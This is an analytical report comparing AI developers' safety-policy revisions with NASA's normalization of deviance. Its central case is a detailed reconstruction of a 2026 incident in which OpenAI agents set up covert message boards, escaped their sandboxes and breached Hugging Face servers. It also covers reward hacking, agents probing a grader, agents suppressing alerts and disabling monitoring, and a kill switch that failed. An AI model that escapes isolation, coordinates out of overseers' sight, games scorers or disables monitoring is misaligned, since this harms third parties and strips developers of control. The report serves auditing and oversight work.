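NASA treated damage as "in family" once it had a precedent. An AI developer could do something similar by recording every attempt to evade a security control as reward hacking, which staff have seen many times and may no longer find alarming. Outsiders rarely see such labels because they are in internal records.

The nearest public example is a capability threshold that Anthropic set in February 2026 for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company specified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also excludes a case in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise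 be, but other factors slow it down and the overall pace stays the same. A large new effect would then count as a continuation of the old trend because the overall pace had not changed.

Anthropic had a respectable reason for this. It wanted the threshold to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace leaves people about as much time to respond as before. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But both changes ruled out a reading under which a model would probably have crossed the threshold sooner. An auditor should ask what internal measurements the people who proposed the changes had already seen.

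### Judging a model against its predecessor

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a new model only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. This meant that it had either at least four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated refinements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a model met neither threshold, no further testing was necessary unless the officer in charge of the policy asked for it.

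Anthropic's rule had two safeguards. The company compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new assessment, and that assessment used fixed thresholds. Comparing a new model with the previous one becomes dangerous when the comparison also decides whether the new model passes.

Suppose a developer's first model takes unauthorized actions in 1 percent of test tasks, and the developer lets each later model's rate be up to 20 percent higher than its predecessor's. After *n* further releases, the highest permitted rate is 1% × 1.2ⁿ.

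| Releases after the first model | Highest permitted rate of unauthorized actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20% |
| 4 | 2.07% |
| 7 | 3.58% |
| 10 | 6.19% |

After ten releases the rate has risen from 1 percent to about 6.2 percent, and every model has passed. A fixed limit of 2 percent would have stopped the fourth release.

Small increases from one model to the next are also hard to detect. In 1,000 test tasks, the first model would take about 10 unauthorized actions and the next about 12, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer would need roughly 43,000 tasks per model. The tenth successor would take about 62 unauthorized actions in 1,000 tasks, which is easy to distinguish from the first model's 10. An auditor who compares the newest model with the oldest can therefore use a modest set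 of tests to find an increase that staff would overlook if they compared each model only with its predecessor.

These numbers are invented, and real rates could fall with every release even under a rule that permits deterioration. Developers also have a fair reason to compare each model with the one before it, because they often replace their tests with harder ones and a score on last year's test may mean little now. They could keep an early model and run it on each new test, which would help show whether a worse result came from a harder test or a worse model.

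### Retiring or weakening a check

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had controlled the risks from a model with misaligned goals. But Anthropic repeated a warning from the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold, and the new version left it out.

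Anthropic's change of policy seems closer to learning than to drift, even though the company appears to have dropped a check just before a model failed it. It stopped relying on a test it could no longer score with confidence, but kept much of the work that crossing the old threshold would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 along with the warning. The new policy also has a threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage. The change would look more like drift if later reports turned out to be less demanding than the argument they replaced.

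An earlier change is harder to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for protecting models from theft, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It began applying ASL-3 safeguards to its models that month. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people bypassing a model's restrictions, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is sensible, but the company cited no new finding to explain the timing.

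The clearest match for NASA's pattern is a minor case from 2024, when Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it. The company completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, disclosed the lapse, and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The explanation is plausible and the three-day delay can hardly have mattered, but an auditor would want to know how often the company relaxes requirements it has missed.

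### Loosening the safety framework

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

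Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only of a rival's "high-risk system". Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The new policy allowed such releases if safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

The competitor clause has a reasonable basis, because one company's restraint achieves less when an equally dangerous product is already available. But the worse the rival behaves, the easier it is to argue that a small relaxation adds little risk. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one would determine the minimum level of safety, and the others would stay somewhere above it. The promise to acknowledge any adjustment is the most useful part for an auditor, who could compare OpenAI's public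 statements with the safeguards it applied.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. It said it would deal with manipulation through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. To stay in the framework, a risk had to meet five criteria, including being measurable and being either instantaneous or irremediable. The criteria are defensible, but they favour dangers that are easy to test. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. That timing is consistent with production pressure but doesn't show why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

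Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its 2025 policy, the company had promised that if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a broader commitment in the original policy, to pause development and deployment whenever the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

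Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay to match competitors who could all show strong safety measures. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that in other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing".

The earlier promise already had an exception in a footnote to the 2025 policy, where Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. By 2026, this reasoning about competitors had moved to the introduction.

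Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Claude models now showed enough biological knowledge that quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high. Governments had acted slowly, and no single company could provide all the security that the most capable models would need. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen".

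The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but thought it more honest to break them openly than silently. Openness doesn't rule out drift, since NASA's waivers were official too. The more important difference is that Anthropic compared the new policy with the old one and explained what it was abandoning, which NASA never did for the O-rings. Anthropic lowered its standard deliberately, but drift could still follow if each new Risk Report, the regular assessment the policy now requires, accepts slightly more than the last.

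The new policy has one safeguard against that. Anthropic may justify a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

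### Closing alerts as harmless

Most alerts from an automated monitor may well be false alarms. If two in every 1,000 were real, a reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99.8 percent of the time. Reviewers can wrongly conclude from that record that alerts are safe to ignore, just as NASA's managers wrongly concluded from safe flights that anomalies were acceptable.

Developers publish little about the alerts they dismiss. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Apparently nobody had recognized those breaches when they happened. A reviewer may have closed an alert, or the monitoring may never have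 produced one. An auditor would need the closed alerts from that period to tell which.

OpenAI handled a later alert well. In September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS, the service that translates internet names into addresses. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this was two months after a public embarrassment, when reviewers were probably especially watchful. Having someone else re-examine a random sample of alerts from a quiet month would be a fairer test.

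### The argument that AI developers are set up to drift

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same organizational conditions that preceded the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

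Those who compare AI developers to NASA say that competition between companies and between the United States and China creates production pressure. They claim this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as they say the launch schedule did at NASA. The published decisions only partly support this claim. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff had to show that a model was below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed it. When Anthropic applied that rule to Opus 4.6, it relied on judgments that it called too subjective. The written policy had not reversed the burden of proof, but the evidence accepted as meeting it may have become weaker.

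In their account, good test scores and uneventful releases create false assurance, and each makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. This is plausible, but they cite no release decision in which a developer reasoned that way. In its discussion of biological risk, Anthropic instead treated the results of its quick tests as a reason to stop claiming that the risk was low.

As an example of structural secrecy, they point to Three Mile Island, where information about the reactor did not reach the people who could have acted on it. They see the same danger in the separation of safety teams, product teams and executives, and cite researchers who left and complained publicly. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its requirement to share complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Protecting sensitive information in a growing company is a good reason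 for the change, but fewer people can now notice an omission.

The comparison between AI developers and Boeing is strongest on oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to supervise. AI developers likewise set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what follows from the results. Calling this "erosion" is slightly misleading, because AI developers have never had a strong regulator.

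These conditions would make drift likely, but they don't show that it has occurred, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They concede that the full evidence for their theory exists only after a failure, and that the record so far is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they propose tracking changes across successive versions of safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions about competitors should become more entrenched.

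Anthropic's changelog is detailed enough to try this:

| Date | Looser | Stricter | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI research; more outside advice | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
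| May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | None | Insiders add little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Many safeguards become recommendations to the industry | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | One company cannot contain the risk alone |
| April 2026 | Research threshold excludes productivity gains alone | Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Parts of the February text were unclear |
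| July 2026 | Fewer employees see complete Risk Reports; research threshold narrowed again | Public reports must indicate redactions | Sensitive information; a threshold that was hard to define |

The result is mixed. The 2026 revisions mostly relaxed Anthropic's commitments to act and extended its commitments to disclose. The provision about competitors became more entrenched, as the drift hypothesis predicts. But Anthropic also cited what it had learned from testing, and it did not attribute any of the changes to a particular rival's release. The test may not be precise enough for this industry, because new models and safety findings appear so often that almost any revision will come soon after both.

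Faults in AI systems are also harder to identify than damaged O-rings. Staff at an AI developer may disagree about whether a model did anything wrong. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes the concern greater, because people cannot correct what they cannot see. That is a fair point about danger, but the same difficulty makes drift harder to demonstrate, because nobody can show that a company came to accept an anomaly without first establishing that the behaviour was one.

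AI developers also have an advantage over NASA because they can record what a model does and run much of it again. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to see whether its new monitoring would have caught it. NASA could not repeat Columbia's launch with better cameras. But each new model is a different system, while the shuttle's joint kept the same basic design for years. An uneventful release is therefore even weaker evidence about the next model than a safe flight was about the next launch.

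AI developers know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own tests might fail. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough if the organizational structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's history gives this argument some support, since the agency did not act on its advisory panel's warning in 1985.

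### Pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI's conduct since July 2026 is the best evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks, with little or no human guidance. The assessment was preliminary, but OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason not to proceed, which NASA did not do with the O-rings on the night before Challenger's launch.

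Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one type of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. After the DNS breach in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also says that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety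 review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI's decisions to pause were costly, and a company that had normalized every warning would not have made them. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI is free of drift, because NASA also stopped flying for faults it recognized as serious, such as damaged wiring, while it continued to accept foam loss. OpenAI paused after its agents had already broken into another company's systems, so the pauses show how it responds to a known failure. Its published incident reports have the same limitation, though outsiders can at least compare them with what the company does next.

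The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is more persuasive, because OpenAI made it before the model's public release. But OpenAI did not specify in its November statement which standard the model had failed to meet. An auditor would ask for that standard, the date it was written, and the test results. If OpenAI later releases the model, the auditor could check whether the model had improved or the standard had changed.

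OpenAI's framework needs the same comparison. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. Much of the text dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Experience with those models may well justify better thresholds, but staff who revise a limit when a model is about to reach it know which wording would allow that model to pass.

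## The warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In the seven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff saw signs at least three times that the agents were getting around their restrictions. OpenAI gave the dates in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, making this the best-documented case of an AI developer noticing unexpected behaviour and carrying on. The company wrote much less about why its staff carried on, and those reasons are needed to tell drift from an ordinary mistake.

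### From the first note to the breach

An agent here is a model with tools and enough time to work through a long task by itself. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and for many tasks it gave them no internet connection and no way to contact one another. Those restrictions are the original baseline. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could install software.

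On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw some disallowed internet access. OpenAI did not name the team or explain what it did with this information.

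A month later, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On 26 June they gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a security monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other machines. The staff then advised that the test did not have to stop.

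The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity took the store offline late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an account the agents had created and other signs that the agents controlled the store. OpenAI shut down the store, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know at that point that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered.

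The repair held for about a day after the tests resumed. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and later that day they set up a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitor flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the intrusion.

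The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI, by its own admission, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI says its own alert came first and Hugging Face then helped confirm the link. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI recognized the attack while it was happening.

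### Three readings of the same record

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The California complaint similarly alleges that the company "ignored or missed" them. Only ignoring a sign, as opposed to missing it, could be normalization of deviance.

The case for normalization is that OpenAI had a clear standard, isolation, and staff noticed departures from it in May, June and July. Somebody advised continuing on 27 June, and somebody restarted the tests on 7 July.

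METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers told its investigators the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. If the researchers knew this in May or June, the behaviour may already have become familiar. But they spoke to METR after the breach, and could have learned it from OpenAI's own investigation.

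There is no evidence that the standard changed. Nobody has shown that the staff who gave the advice in June knew about the sighting in May, let alone relied on it. OpenAI also did not treat the agents' control of the store as normal on 5 July, since it took the store down within a day. The file on the June alert would settle the question. The evidence of drift would be strong if the file noted that agents often did what the alert flagged and that no harm had followed, but the case would be much weaker if it contained only a hurried judgment about one network scan.

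*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) makes normalization look better established than it is. According to the article's summary, OpenAI saw models escape their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. But the decision to let an evaluation run came a month later, and the people who made it may not have known about the escape.

Structural secrecy explains the restart on 7 July better. One team knew something in May and the on-call staff knew more in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage apparently knew none of this. They repaired the problem they could see, which was compromised software. As a side effect, rebuilding the store wiped the message board, removing one of the best clues from the live system.

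This reading fits Vaughan's idea closely because it doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything. But it depends on OpenAI's own statement about what its leaders knew, and that statement protects them. An auditor would want the list of people who received the June findings, and would check whether the July responders opened that file. If the leaders had received a report that mentioned the message board, their problem was inattention or misjudgment.

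The people who gave the advice of 27 June had the important facts in front of them, so secrecy cannot explain it. The most natural explanation is a triage error based on an outdated idea of what agents could do. ExploitGym is a hacking test, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so scanning a network could easily have looked like a model doing its task a little too broadly. OpenAI wrote that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time" and described the breach as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization.

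A single misjudged alert would be an error, but OpenAI also failed to follow up the sighting in May and restarted the tests in July without understanding the messages. The instructions for on-call staff in force on 27 June would help show whether the advice to continue departed from a written rule. If they required staff to stop a test once agents had crossed a network boundary, the advice was an acceptance decision that departed from that rule, but if they left the matter open, there was no such departure.

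Based on the published evidence, the most likely explanation is a misjudgment in June followed by structural secrecy in July. Normalization is still possible, and the two explanations could overlap, since Vaughan counted structural secrecy among the causes of normalization. But the record covers seven weeks and includes only one known decision to continue, which is much less evidence than NASA's nine years of written arguments about O-rings.

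### What training rewarded

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to set a date that its tools gave it no way to set. It took control of its own machine, changed the date from there and was also rewarded.

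Such rewards make the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system increased during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The same model had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were open. NASA mostly did not face this danger from drift. Accepting an eroded O-ring did not make the next one more likely to erode, whereas a model can learn from every departure that its developer fails to notice or correct.

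OpenAI described reward hacking as "a common problem in training and evaluations", found in all current frontier models. This is a persuasive explanation for the agents' behavior. For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that had no honest way to score looked for a dishonest one, as they had learned to do in training.

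Foam loss was common on the space shuttle, so the fact that a problem is common is a poor reason to worry less about it. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), drew a better distinction, between simple shortcuts, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and the more complex cheating the company had begun to see. The post also reports that during a training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat while the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A reviewer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the rise in serious cases.

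OpenAI also called the breach "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. According to OpenAI's own chronology, all three had occurred together in training by late May. The only apparent reason the combination was still unexpected in July is that the people planning the tests had not seen it.

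The familiar label may not describe the attack well. OpenAI's technical report presented it mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the correct answers but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

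### What an auditor could have found by 6 July

An auditor who arrived at OpenAI on 6 July would have had a natural place to start. The company's own models had just taken over part of its research infrastructure, and any sensible sample of incidents would include that one. The next step would be to ask whether anything similar had happened to the same service before. Several pieces of evidence already existed:

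- the alert of 27 June, the finding that agents were using a message board, and the advice to continue;
- the security incident opened on 5 July, along with the contents of the old store, which OpenAI had preserved when it took the store offline;
- the internal team's observation from late May, if anyone had written it down;
- the test results, which would have shown how many ExploitGym tasks no model had ever solved.

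An auditor could have established from the June and July files that isolation had failed twice in nine days, that the second failure was worse, and that OpenAI had fixed a software flaw without finding out why its agents were writing to one another. The auditor could reasonably have recommended keeping the tests closed until someone found out why.

The test results also deserved a closer look. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way. At 30 percent, about 269 of the 898 tasks would be impossible, yet only 198 had never produced a correct answer. If the estimate is right for the tasks OpenAI ran, models had passed about 70 impossible tasks, presumably by cheating. The estimate may be too high, but a pass on an impossible task is a warning, and an auditor can find it without understanding how the model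 passed.

No auditor could have predicted that agents would target Hugging Face, or known about the undiscovered flaws they exploited from 8 July. Agents had already used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May, but OpenAI has found no evidence linking that to the July attack. It is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about the May episode before the investigation.

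Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach either, because the model had already learned the habit in training. But it would have cut short the agents' access to the store, where they first ran their own programs two days later.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and promised a technical report, with a board committee overseeing the review. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, would carry out an outside assessment.

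Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than they had planned. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

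The limits on the inquiry's scope matter more than these numbers for the question of drift. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned reforms. The investigators' task was to explain the agents' behaviour, and they could have learned everything about the attack without asking who gave the advice on 27 June.

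The terms of access allowed METR to describe the scope and conditions of its work, and allowed OpenAI to remove any non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report indicated otherwise. OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

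METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this had affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A governance audit that depends on the company's goodwill would face the same pressure, probably more strongly, because the auditors would be judging the staff who had let them in.

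The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was struck by METR's findings but criticized OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and including none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The omission of the employees' reasoning matters more here. METR supplied much of what was missing about the agents, but its terms did not authorize it to do the same for the staff.

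### Who has to justify continuing

OpenAI conceded in its companion post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the breach. It also wrote there that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which is slightly firmer than the "could have" in its technical report.

Under OpenAI's main reform, the most severe alerts from monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions now page security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the test seems to have continued unless somebody could show that it had to stop. The new rule should put the burden of proof on people who want to continue, a protection Thiokol's engineers lacked on the night before Challenger's launch.

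The June case exposes a weakness in the 30-minute rule. The on-call staff correctly found that the activity behind the alert was real, and they knew which test it came from. If responders dismiss an alert because they can identify its cause, they could follow the rule and still repeat the mistake. They need to establish that the activity is allowed, not just where it came from.

OpenAI's other planned changes partly address this. The company is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, which the on-call staff had seen in June. It is also specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The last may matter most, because the 30-minute rule covers stopping a run and the error on 7 July was restarting one.

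BusinessToday reports that when OpenAI replayed the attack, its expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight. A replay also cannot show how people would have responded to the alert, which matters because the response failed in June even though the monitoring worked.

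The rule also assumes that alerts arrive and that staff can stop a run. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Tom's Hardware reports another incident, in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent (*Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

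### The review of OpenAI's own decisions

In August OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff respond when models misbehave in training and evaluation. That review could answer most of the open questions about May and June. The later work described in the press is mostly about the agents. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* describes a search through about 50 petabytes of records, which had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organizations of unusual agent activity. The search would take months to finish and may turn up more early signals, but agent logs don't record why an employee decided that a signal could wait.

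David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency for part of his three years at OpenAI, argued in an essay summarized by Tom's Hardware that the company fixes safety problems only once they emerge. The repair of 5 July fits that description. But a company that promptly fixes each fault it recognizes can still be unsafe without having normalized deviance. Robinson's criticism, as summarized, also does not address the June decision.

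California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, makes a stronger claim. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and described it as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Eighty cases would be much better material for studying drift than one breach, if the files show when staff noticed each case and what they decided.

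OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't address how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings they had. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the case goes forward, the state could seek the June alert file and the instructions the on-call staff were following, and a judge might see them before any auditor does.

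## Documents that would reveal drift

To find drift, an auditor needs every decision about the same hazard, in order, and the standard that applied on each date. A single file could establish why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue in June 2026, but not whether their standard had changed over time.

The audit procedure proposed below is not an established standard. It borrows from the Challenger and Columbia investigations and from research comparing successive versions of AI developers' policies.

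### The records to request

Final, approved documents are the easiest to collect and often the least informative. The last column lists material an auditor could easily forget to request.

| Record | What it can show | Easily forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly and alert logs | How often a behaviour recurred, who closed each case and why | Closed cases, and similar cases under another label |
| Waivers and exceptions | Which requirement the company set aside, and on whose authority | The date of the last review |
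| Thresholds, test plans and scoring code | What counted as a pass on a given day | Old versions, and edits that kept the same version number |
| Release-decision memos | Who decided to proceed, and on what evidence | Attachments and earlier drafts |
| Dissenting comments | Who objected, and what answer they received | Objections that people withdrew before the meeting |
| System-card drafts | Findings that staff softened or dropped before publication | Reviewers' comments on the drafts |
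| Launch calendar | How close each decision was to a planned release | Planned dates as they stood at the time |

Some developers have promised to keep records like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. OpenAI's framework requires a Capabilities Report on test results and a Safeguards Report on planned protections, both sent to its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's 2025 policy required similar reports to its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Amazon promised a report to senior leaders on any evaluation that exceeds a critical threshold, so there might be no report on a model that scores just below one. xAI and Cohere scored zero for reporting to senior management. The scores cover published promises, so a company's actual records may be better or worse.

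A release memo should also name the person who made the decision. NASA's Flight Readiness Review required signatures from everyone responsible, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this reliance on consensus in effect made nobody accountable.

### NASA's waiver backlog

By 2003 NASA's Critical Items List had 5,396 entries. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 4,222 of them were rated Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 percent of the waivers, or over 1,160, unreviewed for ten years.

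Many of these waivers were probably sound, because some parts of a rocket have no practical backup. A member of the board told Time a month after the accident that the stack was "pretty deep" but that a lot of the waivers were legitimate. The number of waivers is therefore weak evidence of drift. The date each waiver was last reviewed is more useful evidence, because the argument for a waiver can become outdated while the part is still flying.

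The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) warned NASA that waiver decisions were subjective, with few formal or consistent criteria. It also said that the written reasons for keeping a part seemed biased toward proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

After Columbia, a two-year review cut shuttle waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to the Space.com article *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. The starting figure is much higher than the Columbia investigators' 3,233, presumably because it covers every waived engineering or safety requirement, while theirs covers only the most critical parts. An auditor who saw a similar drop at an AI developer would want to know how many waivers ended because engineers fixed the problem and how many because somebody rewrote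 the requirement.

NASA's problem database was a poor guide to foam strikes because staff entered only those that managers had declared In-Flight Anomalies. A search would have missed the large strike of October 2002, which managers had labelled an "action". An auditor who searched an AI developer's log for "reward hacking" could likewise miss the same behaviour logged as "evaluation error". It is safer to search for what the model did, such as editing a test file, and then note which labels the entries carry.

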